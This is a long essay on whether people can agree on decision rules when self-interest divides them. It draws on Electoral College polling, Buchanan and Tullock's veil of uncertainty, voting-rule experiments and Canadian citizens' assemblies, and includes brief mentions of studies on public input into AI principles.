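After the 2000 election, about three-quarters of Democrats but about four in ten Republicans told Gallup they wanted to replace the Electoral College with a national popular vote. Republican support rose to a little over half by 2011, then fell to about one in five after Trump's victory in 2016, when about eight in ten Democrats wanted the change. The rule and the arguments for and against it stayed the same throughout. Republican opinion moved much more than Democratic opinion, and it moved most just after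 a Republican had won the presidency because of the rule.

Democrats' steadier support for a national popular vote could reflect a belief that every vote should count equally, but it has never conflicted with their party's interest, because no Democrat in modern times has won the presidency while losing the popular vote. Republicans who still supported a popular vote after Trump won without one in 2016 are better evidence of principle. Their number has since grown, and in a Pew survey shortly before the 2024 election, nearly half of Republicans preferred a popular vote.

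The influence of self-interest may also depend on whether people notice what they could lose. Small states have more electoral votes per person than large ones, so their residents would lose influence under a popular vote. In a national survey of 700 adults in late 2003, Bowler and Donovan randomly assigned respondents one of two versions of a question about direct election of the president.

| What the question mentioned | Support in small and average-sized states | Support in large states |
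|---|---|---|
| Large states could have more influence | 57% | 52% |
| Small states could have less influence | 46% | 60% |

The two wordings describe much the same shift in power. When the question mentioned what large states would gain, most people in smaller states supported giving up their advantage, at a slightly higher rate than people in large states supported the change. When it mentioned what small states would lose, support in smaller states fell by 11 points. Referendum campaigns spend a lot of money telling people what they might lose.

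### Winners and losers in surveys

Bowler and Donovan also asked people whether the candidates they supported usually won or lost. The two groups differed most on proportional representation for Congress. Of those whose presidential candidates usually lost, 58% supported it, compared with 44% of those whose candidates usually won. The groups were within five points of each other on direct election of the president, term limits for Congress and a national referendum, and majorities of both supported all three.

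Losing usually had only a small effect on which rules people wanted. The survey may understate the effect, since Americans vote in so many elections that only 7% saw themselves as losers on all three of its questions about winning and losing. Losers were less worried than winners about some of the risks of reform. For example, when the question stressed a possible loss, support for a national referendum fell from 79% to 65% among people whose congressional candidates usually won, but barely changed among those whose candidates usually lost.

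Politicians have more to lose from a change of rules than voters do. In *Why politicians like electoral institutions*, Bowler, Donovan and Karp used surveys of members of parliament and candidates in Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. They found that those who had won their elections were less supportive of changing electoral institutions than those who had lost. Politicians usually decide whether to hold a referendum and on what terms, so their interests can shape the choice before voters see it.

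### How much does expecting to win explain?

A person who likes referendums on principle should want them whether or not they expect to win. To test this, Werner (2019) asked 1,289 Dutch adults in *If I'll win it, I want it* about binding referendums on ten proposals, including higher taxes for the rich, later abortions and a ban on cars in town centres. Because the same people answered about every proposal, Werner could see whether their support for a referendum changed when only the issue changed.

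About 65% of respondents supported a referendum on some proposals and opposed it on others, while 20% never opposed one and 16% never supported one. Respondents were more likely to want a referendum when they thought most of the country agreed with them and when they favored the proposed change. People who prefer the existing policy have little to gain from putting it to a vote.

The factors that Werner measured, including education, political interest and trust in politicians, together explained 25% of the variation in support for referendums. The figure fell to 17% without the two measures of how people expected to benefit, which were whether they wanted the policy and whether they expected a majority to support it. Those two measures therefore added eight percentage points, about a third of the explained variation. The other 17 points can't all be attributed to principle, since they include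 distrust of politicians and personal characteristics such as age. Three-quarters of the variation remained unexplained.

The pattern had exceptions. People who wanted to admit more migrants were less keen on a referendum about it. Werner's explanation was that people who like referendums in general tend to oppose immigration. Expected benefits also mattered less to highly educated people. People's general view of referendums still helped predict whether they wanted one on a particular issue, so they also had some stable preference about the procedure. Werner counted any policy preference as an expected benefit, including a wish to help other people.

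Actual results can change people's view of the procedure too. In the United States, support for a national referendum depends on whether people are short-term or long-term winners or losers in elections, according to *Electoral and structural losers and support for a national referendum* (2010). Brummel (2020), in *‘You Can’t Always Get What You Want’*, found that losing a referendum nearly always made people less supportive of referendums, but found little evidence that winning made them more supportive. Support for referendums might therefore slowly fall in a country that holds many of them.

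### Choosing against one's own party

There is also evidence that voters dislike an unfair electoral rule even when it helps them. This is hard to test in real elections because the rules that distort results the most usually favor large parties, whose supporters are also pleased that their party did well. To separate these two effects, Plescia, Blais and Högström ran an experiment in Austria, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom for *Voters dislike disproportionality in electoral systems*. They randomly varied how well a person's party did and how closely seats matched votes, then asked how satisfied people were with the voting rules.

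People were more satisfied when their party did well, but the difference was not very large. Supporters of both large and small parties were less satisfied when seats didn't match votes, even supporters of large parties that gained seats from the mismatch. The pattern was similar in all four countries. Britain's system often produces such mismatches, so if people simply preferred what they were used to, the British should have minded them less than the others did. There was little sign of this.

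Democratic Audit's *Citizen assessment of the political system is fostered by rational considerations* (2016) argues that people who identify with one party and dislike the others should want a system that gives their own party extra seats. Plescia and colleagues' results count against a strong version of this claim, but people in their experiment gave up nothing by disliking an unfair rule. Many Californians disliked setting the commission's map aside but voted to do it anyway, because they thought control of Congress might depend on it.

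Werner's survey offers limited evidence about how people choose when they don't know whether a rule will help them. Respondents who couldn't say whether most people shared their view of a proposal were no more willing to hold a referendum on it than those who thought they were in the minority.

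## Does not knowing who will gain make people agree on rules?

The Dutch respondents who couldn't say whether most people shared their view of a proposal still knew which result they wanted. Some economists hope that people will agree on rules when they know even less. People choosing a rule that will settle hundreds of questions over many decades can't know what most of those questions will be, or how often they will lose, so they may have little to gain from a biased rule. If so, the self-interest that divides people over single decisions could lead them to agree on how to make decisions in general.

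### The costs of deciding together

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) made this argument in "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions," a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They start with one person who asks how many members of a group should have to agree before it can act. She faces two kinds of cost.

External costs are the harm she expects from decisions that other people make against her interests. If any resident of a town could order repairs to his own street and bill all the taxpayers, everyone would order too many repairs, and she would help pay for them. These costs fall as the number of people who must agree rises, and they reach zero under unanimity, because she can then veto anything that would hurt her.

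Decision-making costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise with the number of people who must agree, and very steeply near unanimity. When a proposal needs everyone's support, each member can hold out for a better deal, whereas if it needs only half the group, the others can ignore a member who demands too much and turn to someone else.

The best rule for her is the one with the lowest total cost. These invented figures for a town of 100 people show how the best rule could differ between road repairs and changes to property rights.

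| Votes needed | Cost of deciding | Harm from road decisions | Total for roads | Harm from property decisions | Total for property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 300 | 300 |
| 51 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 150 | 160 |
| 67 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 120 |
| 90 | 50 | 3 | 53 | 30 | 80 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Of these five rules, she would want a simple majority for roads and 90 votes for property. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want stricter rules where a bad decision could harm them more. They saw nothing special about majority rule, because they had no reason to think either cost changes suddenly at the halfway point.

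A religious minority could apply the same reasoning to its day of worship. It might expect so much harm from a bad decision that it would accept only unanimity, or prefer to keep the matter out of politics. But Van den Hauwe (1997), in *Public Choice, Constitutional Political Economy, and Law and Economics*, attributes external costs to decisions that are wrong from the individual's point of view. People with different values will disagree about which decisions are wrong, so they may also disagree about how strict the rule should be.

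### Why a lasting rule may be easier to agree on

Buchanan and Tullock thought people would find it easier to agree on general rules than on the decisions made under them. Someone choosing a general rule expects to be in the majority on some issues and in the minority on others, so he wants a rule that works well in either position.

To support this, they listed what would have to be true before a self-interested person would back a biased rule instead. He would have to predict which issues will come up and how the generally best rule would settle some of them. He would also need to know of another rule that would serve him better on those issues, and his gains there would have to outweigh any losses on the others. Finally, everyone else would have to agree to his rule.

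The last condition is the hardest to meet only because Buchanan and Tullock assumed that choosing a constitution requires unanimity. Real votes on electoral rules rarely require it, so a majority can adopt a map that favors its own party, as California's voters did.

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan later called this uncertainty about a lasting rule's effects the "veil of uncertainty". Their example is a dairy farmer who opposes a cut in milk price supports because he knows it will cost him money. He might still favor a rule against political interference with any prices, since it would also affect what he buys, and he can't easily tell whether he would gain overall.

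The economics website Econlib describes accident liability as Buchanan's standard example. People know a lot about themselves, but most don't know whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so they could agree on who should pay. Even here people aren't completely uncertain, because a trucking company is more likely to injure a cyclist than the other way round.

Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is a thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* about which principles people would choose if they didn't know their class, their talents or their own idea of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces such thinking back to David Hume, who held that people agree in their moral judgments because they can set their own interests aside in imagination. Behind Buchanan's veil, people use everything they know, and agree because they don't know enough to rig the rule.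 His argument is therefore partly a prediction about real people, which historical evidence could show to be wrong. Rawls's argument is about what is fair, and it doesn't depend on anyone being able to forget who they are.

The two veils also hide different things. A Catholic behind Rawls's veil doesn't know that she is Catholic, while behind Buchanan's she knows it and expects to remain one. Rawls's veil therefore removes religious disagreement from the choice, but she may ask why she should follow principles she would have chosen only without beliefs she thinks are true.

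Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that their argument has little relevance to a society sharply divided by race, religion or class, if the division produces predictable coalitions and one has a clear advantage from the start. They thought diverse societies could still agree on a constitution if people moved between groups often enough to keep coalitions temporary. That assumption is reasonable for disputes over taxes, but people rarely change sides on abortion or religion.

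### Which rule would an uncertain voter choose?

*Constitutional Uncertainties*, a chapter on *The Calculus of Consent*, points out that people want a high voting threshold for proposals they oppose and a low one for proposals they favor. Someone who doesn't know which proposals will come up needs a threshold that works well in both cases. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae argued that majority rule is best for such a person, and Michael Taylor proved it more generally.

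Suppose five voters are each equally likely to favor or oppose any change, regardless of what the others think. The table shows how often one of them gets her way.

| Votes needed for change | When she favors it | When she opposes it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (majority) | 11/16 | 11/16 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 15/16 | 0.63 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 1/16 | 16/16 | 0.53 |

Under majority rule, a change she favors passes if at least two of the other four voters also favor it. Those four can vote in 16 equally likely ways, 11 of which include at least two votes in favor. Requiring four votes protects her from more of the changes she opposes, but it blocks even more of the ones she wants.

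This assumes that an unwanted change is as bad for her as not getting one she wants. If it is more than one and a half times as bad, she does better with a four-vote threshold, and if it is more than four times as bad, she should want unanimity. People will weigh the two differently, so they may choose different thresholds even if none of them can predict any vote.

Rae's argument also assumes that voters don't form permanent blocs. If three of the five always vote together, they always get their way under majority rule, while each of the other two gets hers only when the bloc agrees with her, which is half the time. People who know which group they will be in therefore no longer share the same reason to favor majority rule.

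The veil can also end the deadlock in the 19-member council, where the members ranked three voting rules by the policy each rule would select. Suppose they choose a rule before learning their own opinions, and each member is equally likely to be any of the 19. A policy is worth 2 points to members who rank it first, 1 to those who rank it second and 0 to those who rank it last.

| Rule | Winning policy | Total points for all members | Expected points for each |
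|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 16 | 0.84 |
| Runoff | B | 18 | 0.95 |
| Pairwise comparison | C | 23 | 1.21 |

Four members rank C first and the other 15 rank it second, so C has the highest total and all 19 would choose pairwise comparison. When the council's members changed places between disputes, they needed a long series of them to reach this agreement, but behind the veil they need only one dispute.

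### Interests, theories and moral beliefs

The calculation assumes that each member wants whatever she will turn out to prefer. That makes sense if the council is choosing where to hold a summer fair, but not if a member thinks that only policy A respects human life. She will want A even if she turns out to be someone who ranks it last, because she thinks that person is mistaken. She therefore gives 2 points to plurality, which selects A, from all 19 positions, and fewer to the other rules. A member who thinks B is right will want the runoff from every position, so the council is deadlocked again.

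In *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, Vanberg and Buchanan (1989) argue that economists often use "preferences" to mean both a person's interests (what she wants from a rule) and her theories (what she believes the rule will do). In their view, the idea of a constitution as a contract is mainly about reconciling interests, while the idea of politics as dialogue is mainly about theories.

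Not knowing who will gain from a rule can bring people's interests closer together, but they can still disagree about how the rule works. Two people could both want stable government, and have no idea which party they will support in 30 years, yet disagree about whether proportional representation would make governments fall more often. Buchanan and Tullock expected such "conflicts of opinion" to remain, but thought people could settle them through discussion, much as players can discuss the rules of a game before they know which rules will help them. Evidence can help answer the question about proportional representation, though political scientists have argued about it for decades.

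Moral beliefs differ from both interests and theories of this kind. Irish No voters who thought the new abortion law was morally wrong would still have opposed it if they'd had a better prediction of its effects, or if they hadn't known their own age, sex or income.

Real uncertainty about the future may still help people with strong moral beliefs agree on rules. Brennan and Buchanan pointed out that their argument doesn't depend on people wanting money. Whatever someone wants, the more general and lasting a rule is, the harder it is to predict how the rule will affect it. An American opponent of abortion deciding in 1950 whether judges or legislators should have the last word on rights could hardly have known that the Supreme Court would protect abortion in 1973 and stop doing so in 2022. She couldn't have known which rule would best serve her cause, so she might have accepted one that seemed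 fair for other reasons.

Uncertainty about who will gain helps least with existing disputes, because people know roughly how today's judges and voters would decide them. It also doesn't help with someone who thinks that no vote or court should be able to permit abortion.

### Did constitution-makers choose behind a veil?

Vermeule (2001) cites the delegates to the 1787 United States Constitutional Convention in discussing how a long time horizon can keep people from knowing which rules would benefit them. A delegate may want to favor his descendants, but if the rules last long enough, he can't predict whether those descendants will be rich or poor. George Mason of Virginia argued at the convention that the delegates' families would eventually spread through every class, so even a selfish delegate should want to protect the lowest class.

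On this reasoning, constitutions should last a long time. Law & Liberty rejects Thomas Jefferson's idea that each generation should write its own, arguing that everyone would then calculate their immediate advantage.

But the delegates knew which states they came from and roughly how large those states were. Delegates from small states wanted every state to have equal representation in Congress, while those from large states wanted representation by population. The compromise, which gave each state two senators but based the House on population, passed by five states to four, with the Massachusetts delegation split. Southern delegates also wanted to count enslaved people when allocating House seats, even though they couldn't vote, and the convention agreed to count three-fifths of their number. On both questions, delegates mostly wanted the rule that would help their own state.

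The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2010) that people may choose some rules in a constitution without knowing who will gain, but that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages. He cited the United States Constitution as evidence. The Senate supports his view, but his claim about most rules is harder to confirm, because rules that favor nobody attract little attention. For example, the Constitution requires each house of Congress to keep a journal of its proceedings, which did not clearly benefit any state.

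The political theorist Jon Elster studied the motives of constitution-makers in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), using examples from Philadelphia, revolutionary Paris and Eastern Europe after 1989. He distinguished members' personal interests from those of the groups they represent and the institutions they belong to. An assembly that will also serve as the legislature, for instance, has an institutional interest in a powerful legislature. Elster also noted that people who argue in public tend to present their interests as principles. A small party that wants more seats will say that proportional representation is fair. This makes motives hard to judge from speeches, but it may restrain people, since they can't easily defend a rule that helps only themselves.

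A group can try to create a veil. In May 1791 the assembly writing France's constitution voted to bar its own members from the next legislature, so they could no longer expect to use the powers they were giving it. But their friends and political allies still could, and the rule kept the most experienced candidates out of the new legislature. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. Members therefore vote on salaries they might not be in office to receive, although most who run again win.

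People may also be much worse at predicting a rule's effects than they realize, and uncertainty encourages them to choose impartial rules only if they know they are uncertain. In Poland in 1989, the Communist government agreed with the opposition movement Solidarity to create a freely elected Senate and a presidency with substantial powers, which the Communist leader Wojciech Jaruzelski was likely to hold. Solidarity then won 99 of the 100 Senate seats, and its leader, Lech Wałęsa, was president by the end of 1990. The Communists might have wanted a weaker president and a more proportional Senate if they had recognized how little they could predict.

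### Do lasting rules raise the stakes?

The effects of a rule are harder to predict the longer it lasts, but there are also more of them. A party that loses a budget vote can try again the following year, while the large states that lost the argument over the Senate have lived with the result for more than two centuries. Similarly, the political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that governments have more reason to hold out for better terms when an international agreement will last a long time.

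People can be less sure whom a rule will favor and still have more reason to fight over it. Suppose a biased rule gives the side it favors 1 point for each decision and takes 1 point from the other side. If the rule applies to one decision and you are 90% sure it will favor your side, your expected gain is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. If it applies to 50 decisions and you are only 55% sure about each, your expected gain is 50 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 5 points. The incentive disappears only when you think the rule is equally likely to help either side.

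Making a rule easier to change would lower the stakes, but it would also make the rule's effects easier to predict. One compromise is to adopt a lasting rule and review it later. New Zealanders chose their electoral system in 1993, and when they voted on it again in 2011, about 58% wanted to keep it. People who doubt a reform may accept it more readily if they know they will get a second vote, although its supporters may worry about losing that vote.

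Defenders of Buchanan's approach accept that uncertainty may not be enough to produce agreement. Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, writes that people are as self-interested when they choose rules as when they make ordinary decisions, and that wanting rules in their own favor tends to hinder agreement. He concludes that people need rules for choosing rules, to discourage them from seeking privileges. *Rules for Non-Radicals*, Econlib's review of Brennan and Buchanan's book, says that uncertainty substantially increases the scope for agreement, but leaves open whether it makes unanimity a realistic standard.

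The difference between wide agreement and unanimity matters a great deal to Buchanan's theory. Vanberg (2026) explains in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose* that Buchanan and Tullock thought majority rule was legitimate only if the people subject to it had agreed to it beforehand. If 90% of them agree to a constitution because they can't tell how it will affect them, the other 10% may be the people who can tell, and who expect to lose.

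### Agreement behind a veil in the laboratory

Experimenters can create a much better veil than history does, because they can decide people's positions at random after they have chosen a rule. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer did this with groups of students in experiments that they describe in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Each group of five discussed four principles for distributing income:

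- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing a minimum
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

Group members had to choose a principle unanimously, and afterwards a random draw determined each person's income and therefore their payment. The groups were able to agree, and most chose a high average income with a guaranteed minimum, which meant they also had to agree on the size of the minimum. Very few chose to make the lowest income as high as possible, which is close to the principle Rawls had expected people to choose.

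A principle for distributing income is a substantive value because it defines which outcomes are fair. These students still agreed on one, while the students in Skitka, Bauman and Sargis's experiment had trouble agreeing on a procedure when they knew they disagreed about a moral issue. This suggests that agreement may be easier because of the veil, rather than because people are choosing a procedure.

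The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't settle the matter. People can compromise over a guaranteed income by choosing a number between two proposals, and few students are likely to have had moral convictions about their payment for an experiment. A better test would have some groups choose a procedure and others a principle, with and without a veil, for both moral and financial disputes. (Experiments in which groups choose their own voting rules come closer to this.)

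Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind applied the veil to artificial intelligence in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). Across five studies, 2,508 participants played a game in which group members harvested trees from separate fields. Some fields had many more trees than others, and an AI assistant could help with the work. Participants chose whether the assistant should maximize the group's total harvest, which meant mostly helping players who already had good fields, or prioritize the worst-off players.

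Participants who didn't know which field they would have were more likely to choose to help the worst off, and more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position. The second result matters because an agreement made without knowing who will gain is of little use if people abandon it once they find out.

But more people can favour one principle without everyone agreeing on it. Each participant chose alone between two options that the researchers had written, and nobody had to persuade an opponent. The disagreement was also about how to share help, and a veil works best for that kind of conflict. Not knowing which field you will have gives you no reason to change your mind about whether an AI should help a dying person end their life.

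At least one later attempt to involve the public in choosing an AI's principles did not use a veil of ignorance. In October 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, reported that they had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants knew their own politics, religion and income, but they faced some of the real uncertainty that Buchanan had in mind, because nobody knew how people would use chatbots ten years later.

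## Can groups agree on their own decision rules?

If Buchanan was right, people should choose different rules once they know what they stand to gain. Economists can test this in a laboratory, where they control when people learn their stakes. In a typical experiment, each member of a small group proposes a rule for deciding whether to carry out a project that would make money for some members and lose money for others. A computer picks one proposal at random, and the group uses it. Nobody gains by proposing a rule they don't want, so the proposals are a good guide to what people prefer. But the members never have to agree, so these experiments measure how much people's initial preferences differ, not whether they could reach agreement by talking.

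### A vote, a coin or nothing

Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote?*, studied 150 people, mostly students at the University of Mannheim, in groups of three. In one version, the project was equally likely to be worth −€3, −€1, €1 or €3 to each member. In every round, members chose between two of these four procedures:

- a simple majority vote
- a reporting system, in which members state what the project is worth to them, the group goes ahead if the total is positive, and members pay or receive money depending on the reports
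- a coin toss
- never carrying out the project

For the first twelve rounds, members chose a procedure before learning what the project was worth to them. They overwhelmingly preferred the vote or the reporting system to the coin or doing nothing, but split roughly evenly between the first two. The reporting system is the best of the four in theory because it takes account of how much people care, but some people misreported, and in this version the vote would have earned groups more (€1.34 a round against €1.18).

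In the last six rounds, members knew their stakes before choosing a rule. Hoffmann and Renes's estimates imply that when "never" was one of the options, between 85% and 98% of those who would lose from the project chose "never", depending on the version, compared with fewer than 10% of those who would gain. This matters most where a change of procedure needs everyone's consent. In most versions each member had an even chance of losing, so seven out of eight groups of three would include at least one person with a reason to refuse.

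However, "never" is not really a procedure, because its result is certain, so the coin is a better test. In the version above, people who would gain and people who would lose both preferred voting or reporting to the coin. With a majority vote in a group of three, a member gets her way unless both of the others oppose her, so her chance is 75%, compared with 50% for the coin. People with opposite interests can therefore agree on a procedure if it gives each of them a better chance than the alternative. The pattern was less clear in two of the other versions.

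### How many votes should it take?

Suppose each of five people has a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 from a project and a one-third chance of losing €5. If three gain and two lose, the group loses €4 overall, but if four gain and one loses, it gains €3. Someone who doesn't yet know whether she will gain or lose should therefore want the project to need four votes. In general, the best threshold for a group of *n* is *nL*/(*L* + *G*), rounded up, where *L* is the losers' average loss and *G* is the gainers' average gain. Here that is 25/7, which rounds up to four.

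In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) gave 130 people 21 problems like this one. Participants proposed a threshold for a group of five before learning their own stakes. They tended to require more votes when the possible losses were larger, but they proposed the best threshold only 34% of the time. On average, their proposals would have earned groups 63% of the money available, slightly more than the 59% from always using a simple majority.

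The participants had no conflict of interest, since everyone in a group had the same information and the same chances, but they still wanted different rules. In Vanberg and Buchanan's terms, they differed in their theories rather than their interests. About 46% adjusted the threshold much as the formula recommends, while 17% mostly wanted high thresholds whatever the problem. Another 12% tended to protect the wrong side, often making it easy to approve a project that would do a few people a lot of harm. Some of this is probably caution about losing money and some is confusion.

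In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, Engelmann and Grüner (2017) ran a similar experiment in which people learned their own stakes before proposing a threshold. In one version, 45 people in groups of five could gain or lose up to €7, with gains and losses equally likely. The table compares their proposals with those from the later experiment for problems where the average gain and loss were equal. In both cases, a simple majority of three would earn groups the most on average.

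| Votes needed to approve the project | Proposed before knowing own stake | Proposed after knowing own stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 39% |
| 2 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 35% | 13% |
| 4 | 19% | 6% |
| 5 | 15% | 37% |

Not knowing their stakes made people's disagreements milder, but it didn't make them agree more often. Two proposals drawn at random match 23% of the time among people who didn't know their stakes and 31% among people who did, because most of those who knew chose one extreme or the other. But the chance that one person wants to require a single vote and the other wants unanimity is 3% among those who didn't know and 29% among those who did. A group split between three votes and four should find it easier to compromise than a group split between one and five. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different payoffs and participants.

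When people knew what they stood to gain or lose, about 25% of the rules they proposed were not the ones that served them best, but only 4% of their votes on the project itself went against their own interest. This gives some support to Hampshire's hope, because the same people were more willing to put their interests aside when choosing a procedure than when choosing an outcome. They were less willing to do so when more money was at stake. More than a third of their proposals were unselfish when they stood to gain or lose between 10 and 50 cents, compared with about a sixth when the amount was between €1 and €7.

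In another version, each of 55 people had a 20% chance of gaining €14 and an 80% chance of losing €1. One person's gain would outweigh four people's losses, so the best rule was to let a single vote approve the project. Among the proposals from people who would lose €1, 19% were for that rule, 56% for unanimity and the rest in between. Engelmann and Grüner suggest that choosing a rule may feel like a matter of principle. They also suggest that people who have proposed a generous rule may feel free to vote selfishly afterwards. In support of the second explanation, people voted less selfishly when the experimenters imposed majority rule.

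### Values as well as interests

In those experiments, people chose mainly between their own earnings and the group's. *Choosing an Electoral Rule* (Bol, Blais and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's wider values also affect which rule they choose. The study included 252 people in Britain and France, in laboratory sessions of 21. Each person had a position on a scale from 0 to 20, and five candidates stood at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. People earned 9 points minus their distance from the winning candidate, or nothing if they were more than 9 away.

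The participants first held elections under plurality and under approval voting, which let them vote for as many candidates as they liked. They then chose a rule for further elections, once knowing their position on the scale and once not knowing it. When they knew their position, 60% chose approval voting, compared with 62% when they didn't, so ignorance made almost no difference to how much they agreed.

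Whether people knew their position may have made more difference to their reasons for choosing a voting rule. Approval voting had usually spread the earnings more evenly, because it allowed more candidates to win. Among people who didn't know their position, the most egalitarian were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose approval voting than the least egalitarian. Among those who did know, the gap was about 15 points and not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish that the two gaps really differed.

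Egalitarians favored approval voting only in sessions where it had clearly produced more equal earnings. They were therefore judging the rule by its results, as the rival to Hampshire's hypothesis predicts, but not by how much they themselves earned. Hiding people's positions removes their selfish reasons to disagree about a rule, but people who disagree about equality still have a reason to want different rules.

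People's preferences about voting rules can reflect both self-interest and ideology. During the 2012 French presidential election, Blais, Laslier and colleagues invited people to vote for the real candidates on a website under four different rules and then say which rule they liked most (*Citizens' preferences about voting rules*). People preferred rules that helped their favorite candidate. Right-wing voters were also more likely to favor rules that let people vote for only one candidate.

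### Does a rule work better if the group chose it?

People who choose a rule together may be more willing to cooperate under it, even if they chose it for different reasons. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) tested this with groups of four. In each round, members paired off and decided separately whether to cooperate. Each earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 10 and the defector 60, so a member always earned more by defecting, whatever the partner did.

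After ten rounds, the groups voted on whether to give anyone who defected against a cooperator a fine that would cut the defector's 60 points to 48. Sometimes the computer ignored the vote and imposed or withheld the fine at random. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether their group or the computer had made the decision. The fine increased cooperation 40% more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

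The fine made cooperation worthwhile only for someone at least 94% sure that the other player would cooperate. A vote in favor may have led players to expect cooperation from each other. This would fit the results of *The Democracy Effect*, which confirmed the 2010 finding with a different method but found no such effect in a task where people's pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort.

The groups were voting on a fine, not on how to make decisions, but the experiment still suggests that a group can gain something by choosing its own rules. The result is harder to apply to a dispute over values, because everyone in these groups would earn more if everyone cooperated, whereas opponents of abortion don't think they gain anything when the other side follows a rule that permits it.

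### Twenty-two experts and one ballot

In 2010, 22 voting theorists at a workshop in Normandy voted on the best rule for electing a town's mayor. They used approval voting to choose among 18 rules, supporting three or four each on average. Jean-François Laslier, one of the researchers on the French website study, reported the result in *And the Loser Is... Plurality Voting* (2012).

| Rule | Votes out of 22 |
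|---|---|
| Approval voting | 15 |
| Alternative vote | 10 |
| Copeland's rule (most wins in head-to-head contests) | 9 |
| Kemeny's rule (the ranking closest to the voters' own) | 8 |
| Plurality | 0 |

Approval voting won a vote that used approval voting, much as each rule in the 19-member council won the vote held under it. The ballots don't show which rule each theorist liked best, so we can't tell what would have won under plurality. Seven of the 22 didn't support the winner, even though the theorists had no obvious stake in the mayor's election and had studied voting for many years. They were unanimous only in giving no votes to three rules: plurality, which is one of the most widely used in the world, and two little-known ones. New Zealand's voters had also found it easier to reject a rule than to choose its replacement.

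### Two citizens' assemblies

The theorists had expertise, but they had not agreed beforehand on what a voting rule should achieve, and they met for only a few days. Two Canadian provinces gave assemblies of ordinary citizens a common task and much more time. British Columbia's assembly had 160 members, a man and a woman from each of 79 districts plus two Indigenous members, and met from January to November 2004. Ontario's had 103 members, one from each district, and met from September 2006 to the following spring. Organizers chose members by lot from people willing to take part. Both assemblies spent months learning about electoral systems, hearing from the public and deliberating.

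Both narrowed the alternatives to the single transferable vote and a mixed-member proportional system, but they chose differently.

| Vote | British Columbia | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Which new system? | Transferable vote 123, mixed-member 31 | Mixed-member 75, transferable vote 25 |
| Keep the existing system? | 11 for, 142 against | 16 for, 86 for the mixed-member system |
| Recommend the new system? | 146 for, 7 against | 94 for, 8 against |

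The final votes were nearly unanimous, at 95% in British Columbia and 92% in Ontario. These figures overstate how many members shared a first choice, since between a fifth and a quarter of those voting had wanted the other new system. But after losing a fair vote, at least 23 members in British Columbia and 19 in Ontario supported its result by voting to recommend a system they had not voted for earlier.

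The assemblies' different choices don't seem to reflect different values. Ontario's government told its assembly to consider eight principles: legitimacy, fair representation, voter choice, effective parties, stable and effective government, an effective parliament, stronger voter participation and accountability. British Columbia's government set limits, such as compatibility with Canada's constitution and parliamentary system, but mostly let the members decide what to value. Those members chose proportional results, local representation and voter choice, and Ontario's members gave priority to the same three.

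Both new systems serve all three aims, but in different ways. The single transferable vote lets people choose between candidates of the same party, and every member represents a local area, though the areas are larger. The mixed-member system keeps one representative for each small district and adds others from party lists. Two groups can therefore agree on the criteria for a good procedure and still pick different ones, because they weigh the criteria differently or disagree about what "local" requires.

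Party interest doesn't seem to explain the choices either. Bol and colleagues quote a 2011 book on such assemblies by Patrick Fournier and others, which found members "completely unmoved by their personal partisan inclinations." Members couldn't be sure which party a new system would help in twenty years, and they weren't running for office. They also had shared criteria and plenty of time, but no one ran a comparison assembly without these advantages, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

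The subject probably helped too, since few people think it is morally wrong to elect politicians from a party list. The students in Skitka, Bauman and Sargis's experiment had an hour at most to find a procedure, and those divided over a moral issue struggled. More time might have helped them, but an assembly on abortion would include people who already knew which answer they couldn't accept.

Near-unanimity within an assembly is also weaker evidence than the number of members suggests. The members had heard the same lecturers, read the same materials and spent months persuading each other, so the votes of the 153 members in British Columbia and the 102 in Ontario were not independent. As evidence of what informed citizens would choose, each assembly is closer to a single observation, and the two assemblies chose different systems. If British Columbia had held the only assembly, its 146 to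 7 vote might have looked like proof that careful deliberation leads to the single transferable vote. The Ontario assembly's agreement also did not extend to the wider public, since only about 37% of voters supported its proposal in the referendum that followed.

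## Does every procedure need another procedure to justify it?

British Columbia's assembly chose a new electoral system by majority vote, but its members had no say in whether to hold an assembly, fill it by lot or require 60% support in the referendum. Politicians made those choices, and they owed their authority to an election held under the system the assembly wanted to replace. This is the regress of procedures, in which choosing one procedure fairly seems to need a second, choosing the second seems to need a third, and so on without end. If the regress can't stop, agreeing on a procedure may be no easier to justify than agreeing on an answer.

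### Waldron's case for majority voting

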